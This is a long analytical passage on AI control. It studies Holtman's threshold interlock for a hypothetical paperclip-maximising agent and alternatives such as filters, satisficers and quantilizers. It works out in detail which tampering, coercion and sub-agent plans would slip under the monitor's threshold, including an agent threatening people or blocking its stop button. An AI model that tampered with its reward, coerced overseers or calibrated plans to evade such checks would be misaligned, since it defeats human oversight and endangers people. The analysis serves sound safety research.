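A later German survey of 840 workplace safety specialists between 2019 and 2022 still put the figure at more than a quarter of all machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY: handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022) adds that the survey attributed about 10,000 injuries a year to the practice, and that company managers mostly tolerated it. These figures are specialists' estimates, not the results of inspecting every machine. They cover guards and switches, and no comparable record exists for thresholds on planned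 utility. But the same motive applies, because both kinds of device interrupt profitable work to guard against a danger that usually doesn't appear.

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that people frequently defeat guards because a machine offers no safe way to set it up, adjust it or find a fault. The paperclip agent's operators will be in the same position if they can restart it only by raising U_max. They need a way to inspect the plan that tripped the interlock, correct the model if it was wrong, and restart the agent under the old threshold. If the threshold itself was wrong, someone who is not responsible for the factory's output should decide whether to change it.

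## Which tampering plans get past the threshold?

The planner prefers any plan worth more than 400,000 to honest work, but the interlock stops the agent only above 450,000. The planner would therefore choose a tampering plan worth 430,000, and the interlock would not stop it. The number of tampering plans between these two values depends on how much the agent stands to gain and lose by tampering. The derivation below is this report's, not Holtman's, and uses the same illustrative figures as before.

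### The gap between honest work and the threshold

Let V be the value of the honest plan and p the chance that tampering succeeds. Let T be the value of the tampering plan if it succeeds, and F its value if it fails. The expected utility of tampering is then

pT + (1 − p)F.

The planner chooses tampering when this exceeds V, and the interlock halts the agent when it exceeds U_max. Solving for p gives two limits:

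- The agent prefers tampering if p > (V − F) / (T − F).
- The interlock halts it beforehand if p > (U_max − F) / (T − F).

Between the two limits, the agent goes ahead.

Suppose the input registers cannot hold a number above 5,000, and the agent loses one step of production by trying to tamper. Success brings 5,000 a step from the next step onwards, so T is 0.99 × 500,000, or 495,000. If failure is harmless, the agent returns to honest work one step late, and F is 0.99 × 400,000, or 396,000. The agent tampers if its chance of success is above about 4%, but the interlock halts it only above about 54.5%. A plan with a 50% chance of success is worth 445,500, so the interlock lets it go ahead.

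If failure permanently destroys the factory, F is 0 and the range shrinks to between about 80.8% and 90.9%. The agent risks losing all 400,000, so it tries only when success is likely, and that high chance of success pushes U_p towards the threshold. When failure is harmless, the agent risks only 4,000, so it will try even when success is unlikely and the attempt barely raises U_p. The interlock is therefore weakest against tampering that uses few resources and that the agent can abandon without further loss.

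These figures assume a single attempt. If the agent can keep trying, with the same chance p of success at each step, the value W of its plan includes later attempts, so W = 495,000p + 0.99(1 − p)W. The agent still starts tampering when p is above 4%, but the interlock now halts it above about 9.1% instead of 54.5%.

### After the attempt begins

The agent replans at every step, so U_p can cross the threshold partway through an attempt. Suppose a longer plan has even odds of success, depending on whether the agent can open the cabinet around its registers. Once the cabinet is open, success is nearly certain and U_p rises well above 450,000. The interlock then stops the agent before it writes anything.

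If the last move is the uncertain one, the interlock halts the agent too late. The registers already hold 5,000 and U_p is 500,000 when the interlock trips at the next comparison, and it trips only if the tampering has left its own software intact. A ruinous failure doesn't trip it, because U_p falls to zero and the interlock has no lower limit.

Some tampering stays under the threshold even when it is certain to succeed. If the agent can make the sensor count every tenth clip twice, it collects 4,400 a step. The plan is worth 435,600 before the attempt, and U_p settles at 440,000 afterwards.

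Raising the threshold to leave room for legitimate improvement also leaves more room for undetected tampering. The earlier allowance for better methods and model error led to a threshold of 620,000. If the registers hold at most 5,000, no tampering plan can reach that figure, so the interlock would miss every one, both before and after the attempt. A deliberate reward ceiling has the same effect as a small register.

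### Why the interlock suits extreme wireheading

The gap narrows quickly as the registers get larger. The table shows the chances of success at which the agent tampers without first tripping the 450,000 threshold, again for a single attempt that takes one step.

| Highest number the registers can hold | Range if failure is harmless | Range if failure is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 8.1% to 100% | 89.8% to 100% |
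| 5,000 | 4.0% to 54.5% | 80.8% to 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% to 9.1% | 40.4% to 45.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% to 0.055% | 0.40% to 0.45% |
| 1.8 × 10^19 (64 bits) | both limits below 1 in 10^15 | both limits below 1 in 10^15 |

The width of each range is (U_max − V) / (T − F), which is close to zero when T is enormous. With 64-bit registers and ruinous failure, the agent would tamper only if it put its chance of success between about 2.2 and 2.5 in 10^16. It would do honest work if its estimate were lower and be halted if it were higher.

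The SI agent also has no reason to aim for the gap by keeping a plan's utility down to 449,000, because its planning world contains no interlock. If it knows both how to make the sensor double-count and how to write 10^19 into the registers, it chooses the higher-utility second plan, and the interlock halts it. Modest tampering gets through only when the agent has found no plan with higher utility.

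Theoretical work sometimes assumes a bounded payoff that the interlock would catch. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no agent maximizing a single reward can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. Each environment in the class offers an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. If the paperclip agent could earn at most 4,000 a step by ordinary means, that action would be worth over 792,000 after one lost step, so a threshold of 450,000 would halt the agent before it acted. But the planner would also choose tampering that reliably raised its reward by only 10%, and the interlock would miss that plan.

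### Tampering and accidents that the model does not foresee

A better threshold helps only with plans whose rewards the model predicts. Suppose the paperclip agent tries a new lubricant to speed up the wire bender, and the shine on the wire makes the sensor count every clip twice. The model predicts only a small gain in clips, so U_p is close to 400,000 when the agent acts. After the learning system updates the model to reflect the higher counts, U_p rises to about 800,000 and the interlock trips, but by then the agent has interfered with its sensor. If the shine added only 10% to the count, the interlock would never trip.

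A model can also predict the reward from tampering but not the damage. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, imagines an agent that runs a car factory and whose computer is in a separate building. Sensors monitor the space around the computer, and the reward function penalizes the agent if anything enters it. The agent considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots, driving the robot into the building and injecting a false production count.

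The learning system has no data on spotted robots in that building. It wrongly predicts that the dots will reduce the chance of a penalty to 0.027% per step, so the agent sets off. The sensors detect the robot as soon as it enters, which should correct the prediction, but in Holtman's story the correction comes too late. The tampering corrupts the agent's software, and the factory explodes, killing several people nearby.

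Holtman's 2020 design has no threshold on planned utility. Adding one might have stopped the robot, because the agent expected a higher count. The design caps the production reward at twice the expected rate. A threshold at 1.125 times the honest value could therefore stop the plan, but one above twice that value could not. Neither threshold would detect the explosion, because the model never predicted it.

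In a second story, the agent changes the factory equipment to speed up production, which starts a subtle runaway process, and the factory explodes twenty minutes later. The plan involves no tampering, and its expected gain may be small enough to pass under any workable threshold. Holtman considers this kind of risk harder to estimate than the first. Engineers can simulate how well a learning system predicts when objects entering a building will set off a sensor, but feedback between machines is much harder to simulate reliably. When an agent deals directly with people, who also learn and react, the gap between simulation and reality is even harder to judge.

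### Random exploration

Many learning agents occasionally act at random to find out what their actions do. Holtman defines an agent that draws a random number in each step, performs a random action if the number is no greater than X, and otherwise follows its best plan. U_p is the value of the best plan, so it does not change when the agent departs from that plan.

Suppose that X, the share of steps on which the agent acts at random, is 1%, and that one random action in a million would damage the interlock. Over 10,000 steps the agent takes about 100 random actions, so it has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging the interlock, regardless of the threshold.

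Holtman keeps the SI agent's definition short by leaving out exploration, so an engineer would have to decide where to add it. If the agent drew random actions after checking the mode variable, and these could override the check, it would still act occasionally when halted. It is safer to allow random actions only while the mode is "go".

Holtman proposes turning random exploration off whenever sensors detect an intrusion near the computer or the clip counter. A random movement could still carry a robot arm into the protected space, but the planner would choose every action after that. This would not prevent a random action from causing damage from outside that space, for instance by overloading the power supply. Designers can't remove exploration entirely, because the learning system needs it.

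### Damage to the interlock as a side effect

The SI agent has no direct incentive to remove its interlocks, but it has no incentive to preserve them either. Holtman notes that the agent in the planning world is mostly indifferent to the atoms between its input and output registers. It may move them to reach the registers or to use them for something else. For example, it might take apart the input terminal that people use to replace its reward function, for spare parts and scrap metal.

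If the cabinet that houses the interlock contains enough steel for 2,000 paperclips, taking it apart can add at most 2,000 to planned utility. That brings U_p to 402,000 at most, even if the work doesn't reduce utility elsewhere. The interlock cannot detect that these clips come from its own housing.

A very small gain can be enough to make an agent tamper. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can press or disable its own stop button. If doing so cuts production by 1% in that one step, the agent leaves the button alone. If production stays the same, the agent is indifferent, and if it rises by 1%, the agent presses or disables the button. For the paperclip agent, 1% of one step's output is 40 clips, which would raise U_p from 400,000 to 400,040.

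The remedy is to make the agent lose more by interfering than it gains. Holtman suggests placing the input terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap closer to the machines. The 2019 paper describes a stop button in which a remote centre keeps sending signed permission messages, and the agent stops when the messages stop. To defeat this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre for its key, either of which would take resources away from production.

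These measures depend on the agent correctly predicting the downsides of tampering. Holtman notes that an SI agent could still damage its interlocks because of an unrelated incentive, a failure of the learning system, or an unsafe random action. He concedes that no technique can provably reduce the combined risk to zero in a complex environment, and that one can always construct an unlikely story in which the agent becomes unsafe. He therefore recommends giving any powerful agent several independent safeguards, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail at once.

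### Coercion

An agent can also disable its stop button to make people work for it. In Holtman's example, the agent considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make paperclips. The button has no effect on the agent in the planning world, but the people modelled there do not know that, so they may run for the button instead of obeying. If the model represents their minds accurately, it predicts that threats work better once the agent has blocked their way to the button.

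The plan begins with a race between the agent and its overseers. If the model predicts that the overseers will always win, the agent loses its incentive to control the button. If the agent has a good chance of winning, coercion may become its best plan. Holtman calls the case "lucky" if the plan is so promising that U_p exceeds the threshold and the interlock stops the agent before its first move. In the "unlucky" case, U_p stays below the threshold and the agent has become unsafe.

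The formula for the gap applies here too. Suppose that the agent loses ten steps of production to coercion and then doubles output to 8,000 clips a step, so that success is worth about 723,500. If coercion fails, the people close the factory for good and the plan is worth nothing. The agent attempts coercion if its chance of success exceeds 55.3%, but the interlock halts it only above 62.2%. At 65% the plan is worth about 470,300 and the interlock stops it, while at 60% it is worth about 434,100 and the agent goes ahead.

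So the overseers can be safer facing an agent that is more confident of beating them. Slightly better defences might lower the agent's chance of success from 65% to 60%, and it would then attack instead of halting. To remove its incentive to attack, the overseers would have to bring that chance below 55.3%, and the agent's model would have to reflect this.

The size of the planned reward also matters. The interlock would easily catch an agent that planned to fight people for a reward of 10^10000, but a plan to use forced labour in a factory is harder to distinguish from ordinary progress because it yields a modest number of real paperclips.

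Holtman mainly advises that people and automated systems watch for any move to block the button, and press it before the agent can block it. If designers can interpret and edit the planning world, they could also give the people in it weapons or allies that real people lack, so the agent expects to lose a fight. He warns that the same edit may make his agent with an input terminal more dangerous. The edit also requires a far more transparent model than the interlock does.

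### Slow growth

The interlock is meant to catch rapid growth, but it can also catch slow growth that the agent foresees. If output will rise by 0.1% every step from now on, U_p is already about 444,000, and the interlock trips 14 steps later. It would miss growth that levels off at 4,400 clips a step.

A 10% gain in clips gives the same U_p whether the agent buys better wire or takes control of the only road to the factory, so a small gain doesn't show that a plan is harmless.

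Slow growth is most likely to get through if the owners keep raising the threshold. Suppose that whenever U_p has nearly reached the threshold, they inspect the factory, find nothing wrong and raise the threshold by 12.5%. After ten increases the threshold is 3.2 times as high as at the start, and after twenty it is more than ten times as high. An overnight jump of that size would have halted the agent at once. Slow growth does give the overseers time to use the stop button, but this helps only if they compare the agent with what it was at the start and not just with last year.

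### Sub-agents

The interlock can halt an agent that is building a sub-agent, but it doesn't stop a sub-agent that is already finished. It therefore trips too late if the sub-agent turns out to be better than its builder predicted. Suppose the paperclip agent spends one step building a sub-agent that should add 400 clips a step. The plan is worth 435,600, which is below the threshold, so the agent goes ahead. The sub-agent then finds a way to double the factory's original output, U_p rises to 800,000, and the interlock stops the builder. The sub-agent keeps running, and if its job were to feed false counts into the registers, the tampering would continue.

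Holtman thinks the sub-agent is unlikely to have interlocks of its own. The SI agent builds it to get more reward in the planning world, where interlocks add no reward. If a stop function would reduce the number of paperclips made by even one, the best plan is to build the sub-agent without it.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* simulates an agent that makes petrol cars and can build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent. The agent can choose a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that does not, at the same cost. At some point people will press a button that makes petrol cars undesirable.

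An ordinary agent avoids the unstoppable line because it anticipates the penalty for petrol cars after the button is pressed, but it also spends resources lobbying people to delay the press. An agent designed to plan as if nobody will ever press the button does not lobby, and is indifferent between the two lines. Holtman restored the preference for the stoppable line by adding a large penalty for any situation where the agent could not carry out its shutdown task. In another variant, he let the planner take slightly more account of what follows the press. This also ruled out the unstoppable line, but it gave the agent a weak incentive to lobby again.

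Neither correction works for a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. The reward function that applies after the button press counts finished cars, so it doesn't penalize making engines forever, and none of the simulated agents has a reason to make the sub-agent stoppable.

Holtman offered several partial answers. An agent that is unsure what it will need later has a reason to build helpers that it can stop and reassign. Society could also make sure that components with stop functions are always the cheapest to buy. Designers could penalize unstoppable sub-agents directly, but they would first have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" with few loopholes. Holtman's test case is a hobby club, subsidized by the agent, where people build petrol engines. The agent can stop paying, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from continuing with their own money.

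The first of these answers helps a halted SI agent only if designers have given it a shutdown policy that includes a stop signal to every known helper. A stoppable helper takes orders from the agent that built it, and without such a policy the halted agent never sends the order to stop. In 2021 he still described the general problem of stopping all possible sub-agents as unsolved.

Two later proposals build the requirement into the agent's goals. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, aims for corrigible goals, which give an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or other changes made through designated channels. The method lets the agent refuse changes without penalty, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. To cover sub-agents, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that lacks the same property, set larger than any advantage the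 agent could gain by creating it.

The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that designers could, for now, approximate the list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss a helper that runs on a hand-written program and would not settle the case of the hobby club. Hudson also concedes that an agent may still prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

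Nayebi instead divides the agent's goal into five parts and gives obedience and access to the off switch priority over the task. Nayebi claims a limit on the probability of a safety violation, which also covers agents that create further agents, if the system learns each part accurately and plans nearly optimally. The limit is above zero and does not cover an agent that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate the requirements, but checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

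## Why halt the agent instead of discarding the plans above the threshold?

Halting the paperclip agent stops its legitimate work along with the tampering. Its designers could instead have the planner discard every plan whose utility exceeds 450,000 and carry out the best one left. The factory would keep running, and the filter would remove the plan to gamble on tampering with the registers, which has a utility of 10^9998.

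### How a filter turns the limit into a target

The best plan left is unlikely to be honest. Suppose the agent can write any number into its input registers, with certainty, at the cost of one step's production. Writing 4,545 in every later step is worth

0.99 × 4,545 / (1 − 0.99) = 449,955.

The plan to write 4,545 is below the limit and worth almost 50,000 more than honest work, so the agent tampers. Writing 4,546 would raise the plan's value to 450,054, and the filter would discard it. One step later, the lost production is in the past and no longer counts against the plan, so writing 4,545 a step is worth 454,500. The filter discards that plan too, and the agent lowers the number to 4,500, which makes the plan's value exactly equal to the limit.

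Holtman's SI agent has no interlock in its planning world, so with the same options it would choose to write the largest number it could, and then halt. The filter puts the limit inside the search, so the agent in effect looks for the most valuable plan worth no more than 450,000.

The filter also makes coercion more likely. An agent with a 65% chance of forcing people to double its output has a plan worth about 470,300, which trips the interlock. A filter would discard only that plan, so the agent could make the same threats but demand 7,650 clips a step instead of 8,000. If its chances stay the same, the new plan is worth about 449,700, which is below the threshold, and the agent goes ahead.

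A much lower limit would remove the agent's motive to tamper. With a limit of 380,000, the agent can reach it honestly by slowing production to 3,800 clips a step. But the agent would also lose nothing by tampering, and it may have thousands of plans worth about 380,000, honest and dishonest, with no rule for choosing among them. The designers would also need to know the value of honest work to set a limit below it.

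If the agent only discarded these plans, the overseers also wouldn't learn that its model now contains a way to write 10^10000 into the registers. If it halts, they at least know that something has changed.

### Counting reward only up to the limit

A second alternative keeps every plan but stops counting reward at the limit. If the limit is 450,000 and a plan might produce a discounted total of 10^19, the agent counts that outcome as 450,000. The limit applies to the total rather than to the reward in each step.

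The agent applies the limit to each outcome before averaging, and this order matters. In a forum discussion of agents designed to make only nine paperclips, a commenter contrasted min(E[U], 9), which caps the average, with E[min(U, 9)], which averages the capped outcomes. A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 clips has an average of ten clips, so its value is the maximum of nine under the first formula but almost zero under the second.

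Capping each outcome therefore removes the worst gambles. A 1% chance of 10^10000, with ruin otherwise, is worth only 4,500. But honest work is worth only 400,000, so if failure is ruinous, the agent will still tamper when its chance of reaching 450,000 exceeds 400,000 / 450,000, or 88.9%. If failure loses only one step of production, a 7.4% chance of success is enough.

Suppose new machinery raises honest output well past the limit, except for a 5% chance of a breakdown that would hold the total to 300,000. The honest plan is worth 0.95 × 450,000 + 0.05 × 300,000 = 442,500. A tampering plan that is worth nothing if it fails beats the honest plan if its chance of success exceeds 98.3%. The size of the reward no longer matters, because both plans can reach the limit, and the agent picks the surer one.

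A more drastic proposal is an agent that cares only about binary rewards. Its decision process treats a reward of 1 as 1 and any other number as 0, so the agent would gain nothing by setting its reward to 10^10000. The rule has to be in the decision process because the agent might rewrite it if it were in the reward function.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step in which the sensor counts at least 4,000 clips, and honest work achieves this in 98% of steps. Over 100 steps, the honest plan is worth 98. A plan that spends the first step tampering and earns 1 in every later step is worth 99. Ring and Orseau's agents also used the delusion box because it was worth more to them than acting honestly.

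The table gives the chance of success above which each agent would tamper, assuming a single attempt that takes one step.

| What the agent maximizes | If failure is harmless | If failure is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| All reward, with 64-bit registers | 2.2 in 10^18 | 2.2 in 10^16 |
| The total up to 450,000, with honest work worth 400,000 | 7.4% | 88.9% |
| Binary reward, with honest work 98% reliable | 49.5% | 99.0% |

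So the binary agent is much safer than an ordinary maximizer when tampering is dangerous and honest work is dependable. Overseers could make tampering more dangerous by punishing any they detect, but they would sometimes punish honest work by mistake, which makes it less dependable. If they rolled a die and acted on only one detection in six, they would make fewer such mistakes but also let five out of six detected tamperers go unpunished.

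### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behavior that aims for an aspiration level instead of an optimum, according to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026).

If the paperclip agent accepts any plan worth at least 380,000, then honest work, writing 4,545 into the registers, and gambling on 10^10000 all qualify. The agent may well find the honest plan first, because making clips is simpler than breaking into a computer, but then its safety depends on the order in which it searches, not on the aspiration level.

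Setting the level too high is worse. No honest plan reaches 450,000, so with the level set there, the agent keeps searching until it finds a plan that does, and that plan may be tampering. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports a related effect in a much simpler setting, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. If the level is too high, the learner's exploration never settles.

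Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to modify itself may not remain one. His example is an agent that aims for nine expected paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure it has built ten. The agent may find it hard to work out a strategy that reaches the target but easy to rewrite itself as a maximizer. A maximizer would achieve at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so the rewrite is a good way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless there are very well-designed rules against such moves.

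A reply to Armstrong described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she can take nine clips or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5 clips. As a maximizer she would refuse them and could expect nine, so she has to become one before the toss to reach her target.

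Other commenters doubted that the argument applies in general. A satisficer whose present plan already meets the target has no need to change, though it has no reason to refuse the change either. An agent that chooses a complete strategy at the start, instead of one move at a time, can plan to refuse the nine clips without rewriting itself. But several thought a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, and the maximizer could keep working after its builder was satisfied.

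A satisficer would also make Holtman's interlock less useful. The interlock detects a wireheading plan because the planner ranks that plan first. If the planner stops at the first acceptable plan, worth 400,000, the interlock reads 400,000 even when the model contains everything the agent needs for the gamble.

Later work tries to supply the missing rule for choosing among acceptable plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected total within a target set, where the total can cover several quantities at once. They use performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that achieve this. For the paperclip agent, a target between 390,000 and 410,000 would exclude wireheading. It would still admit a plan, worth 396,000, to write 4,000 into the registers in every step and let the machines rust,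 so the safety criteria would have to exclude that plan.

### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how far the agent can depart from behavior that people already trust. The designers start with a distribution of actions, which could reflect how likely a human operator is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action from it at random. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

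The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q scales up the probabilities of what remains by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let h(a) be the harm done by action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

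expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

If the trusted operator would tamper once in a million choices and q is 1%, the quantilizer tampers with a probability of at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. A maximizer with the same options would tamper every time. If tampering destroys honest production worth 400,000, the expected loss is at most 40 for the quantilizer, compared with 0.4 for the operator. If tampering also kills people, a chance of one in 10,000 may be far too high.

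The bound holds however large a reward the agent expects from tampering, because utility affects only the ranking. A plan worth 10^9998 ranks first, but it is no more likely to be drawn than any other plan in the top 1% with the same trusted probability.

Quantilizing also answers part of the objection to satisficers, which is that building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid building one if doing so is rare enough in the trusted distribution.

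*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method as almost as good, which is to draw 100 actions from the trusted distribution and take the best one. The chance that the 100 include the one-in-a-million tampering action is again at most one in 10,000.

### What the quantilizer's bound requires

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* limits the case for quantilizers to tasks where the trusted distribution is in fact safe and light filtering is enough. If the operator tampers once in 100 choices instead of once in a million, a quantilizer with q at 1% may tamper every time. Records of real factory workers might be a poor basis for that distribution, since people often defeat the protective devices on industrial machines.

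*When to use quantilization*, a forum post by Ryan Carey, defends a weaker form of trust, in which teachers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward function but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for an operator who would never think of opening the register cabinet, but less so for one who props open a safety gate every morning.

The agent also has to draw a whole plan at once. Suppose tampering takes three moves (crossing the floor, opening the cabinet and writing a number) and the operator makes each with a probability of 1%. The complete sequence then has a probability of one in a million, and an agent that quantilizes over complete plans carries it out with a probability of at most one in 10,000. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each step can make each move 100 times as likely, so it might carry out all three with certainty.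 MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Holtman's agent replans at every step, so designers could not simply replace its planner with a quantilizer and keep the one-in-10,000 limit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the direction of the reward function's error also matters. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the reward function can overstate true performance but can understate it only by a limited amount. Wireheading makes the reward overstate performance, so it is the kind of error that favors quantilizing. If the reward can understate performance without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the reward has a better guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

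Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading rewards. In one, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line but is rewarded for how far it has moved to the right. Another rewards a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which the player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Agents trained to maximize the misleading rewards exploited them in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than these agents.

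The results were weaker when compared with plain imitation of human play. A quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The theorem assumes access to the full distribution, but the quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, which may explain part of the gap.

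Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a version without human demonstrations. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state of its environment, then picks a state at random from those with high observed reward and stays there. In some states the observed reward is corrupt, meaning that it differs from the true one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fraction f of corrupt states, the agent's long-run loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most

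1 − (1 − √f)².

That is 0.19 if one state in 100 is corrupt and about 0.02 if one in 10,000 is. The proof assumes that high-reward states are common, that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, and that no state traps it. The paper acknowledges that the second assumption typically fails outside toy problems. The third would fail for the paperclip agent if visiting the tampering state wrecked its computer.

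A more basic difficulty is how to count the states. If every number that a 64-bit register can hold is a separate state, those with a false count above 5,000 outnumber the rest by more than 10^15 to one. A random draw from the high-reward states would then almost certainly pick a corrupt one. Treating all options as equally likely therefore doesn't make a distribution trustworthy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes several decision rules, including quantilizing over a uniform distribution.

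Holtman's interlock is much easier to design than a capable quantilizer, which nobody has a standard way to build. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in a newsletter discussion by Forethought, a research organization, calls training one an open problem.

### The cost of a halt

Unlike a planner with a filter, the SI planner does not steer toward the limit, but halting the agent also stops its useful work. If engineers need 100 steps to inspect the paperclip agent and restart it, the factory loses about 253,600 of the 400,000 that honest work would have earned from that point on. If they never restart it, the factory loses the full 400,000. The factory loses only money, but an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation could do serious harm by stopping.

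Designers can reduce the loss with Holtman's option of a prepared shutdown policy. The policy could keep the machines running under a fixed program that makes 3,000 clips a step. Over the same 100 steps, the program would produce clips worth about 190,200, which would recover three-quarters of the loss. It does no planning, so it wouldn't look for a tampering plan worth 449,955. But somebody has to write and test the program in advance, and it will work only if the agent has left the machines in a condition the program can handle.

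## Why is a stopped agent not the same as an agent unwilling to tamper?

The interlock halts the paperclip agent before it can carry out its gamble on the registers, but the agent's planner still ranks that gamble above every honest plan. An agent is unwilling to tamper only if its planner ranks an honest plan highest even with an accurate model of the tampering plans available to it.

### Ranking plans and carrying them out

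The planner compares plans with one another, while the interlock compares only the winner with the threshold. Neither result implies the other, so all four combinations can occur in the factory:

| Plan ranked first | Agent keeps running | Agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Makes clips as usual (400,000) | Expects clips from a second production line (800,000) |
| Tampering | Makes the sensor count every tenth clip twice (435,600) | Gambles on the registers (10^9998) |

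We therefore can't be sure whether an agent was about to tamper just from whether it halted. An agent that ranks honest work first may still be willing to tamper. At step 1,000, the paperclip agent ranked honest work first only because its model did not yet contain the registers.

### After a restart

Suppose an engineer sets the mode back to "go" and changes nothing else. The agent has the same observational record, so it learns the same model, finds the same gamble and halts again in its first step. If the engineer also wipes the record, the agent works until it rediscovers the registers, which took 1,000 steps the first time. It stays useful for longer only if something changes the gamble's value or removes the option.

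Until then, safety depends entirely on the interlock. If the interlock fails to trip once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, each restart carries a 0.1% risk that the gamble goes ahead. Over 100 restarts, the risk is about 9.5%. If someone copies the planner and its model to another computer without the interlock, the copy will start on the gamble at once, whereas an agent unwilling to tamper could keep making clips without an interlock.

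### Restarting until a version runs

Engineers who need the factory working might adjust the agent, switch it on, and adjust it again whenever it halts. The argument against doing this rests on reasoning, not experiment. The interlock lets a version run if its planned utility is below the limit, whatever the cause. The engineers may have removed the motive to tamper, or they may instead have shortened the planner's search so that it no longer reaches the gamble, or retrained the model on data in which the register cabinet never appears.

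Suppose that, of every 100 adjustments, 5 make the agent unwilling to tamper, 15 only bring the reading below the limit, and 80 leave the agent halting. The first version that runs is then a real repair in 5 / (5 + 15), or 25%, of cases, however many attempts failed before it. Engineers who know why the agent halted can raise this share by aiming their adjustments at the cause.

None of this requires an agent that hides its intentions. The engineers do the selecting, and they select for a low reading.

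Conitzer has a similar concern about AI systems that can shut themselves down when they become too capable. If developers respond to a shutdown by releasing a version that can't shut itself down as easily, the original failsafe was pointless. His sketch of a safety proof therefore has to assume that people stop building stronger systems after the first shutdown. He accepts that resuming might make sense if studying the shutdown gave people good reason to feel comfortable continuing. But he thinks that if they keep building stronger systems, a dangerous capability that nobody anticipated will probably emerge eventually.

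### The case for stopping the agent

The interlock doesn't need a correct account of human goals. Holtman expects any goal that people specify for an AGI to be somewhat inaccurate, whether they write it by hand or have a machine learn it from examples. A very powerful system might achieve a slightly faulty goal perfectly and cause serious harm. Changing such a system's goals also means specifying them, at least in part, with the same risk of error. The interlock only compares planned utility with a threshold, and it works best when the fault in the reward is most extreme.

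The halt also gives the overseers time. At step 1,001 the factory is idle but intact, and they can spend a month on the problem if they can accept the lost production of clips. They also learn from the halt that there may be a route to the registers. If the route is real, another agent or a human intruder might find it. An agent that was unwilling to tamper would have gone on making clips for years without alerting anyone that the register cabinet was unlocked.

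The interlock can also be one of several independent safeguards, which Holtman recommends. He thinks policy discussions have to be about reducing the risk to a level the benefits justify, and several layers can achieve this even if each is imperfect. If measures aimed at the agent's motives fail 1% of the time, and the interlock misses 5% of the resulting tampering plans, tampering gets through in 0.05% of cases.

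That multiplication assumes independent failures, which is optimistic here because the interlock and the agent's motives depend on the same learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that a repair robot can pass safely through the register cabinet, the planner may send it through, and the interlock will detect no unusual utility. A person watching the cabinet, or a lock on its door, would add more protection than a second test of the model's predictions.

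### The case for changing what the agent wants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom holds that people must have one or the other in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

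Trip wires are a form of capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes them as tests run on a system without its knowledge, followed by a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. They can test the system's behavior, its abilities or the content of its thinking. Holtman's interlock tests ability, as estimated by the agent's own planner, and does not need to be secret.

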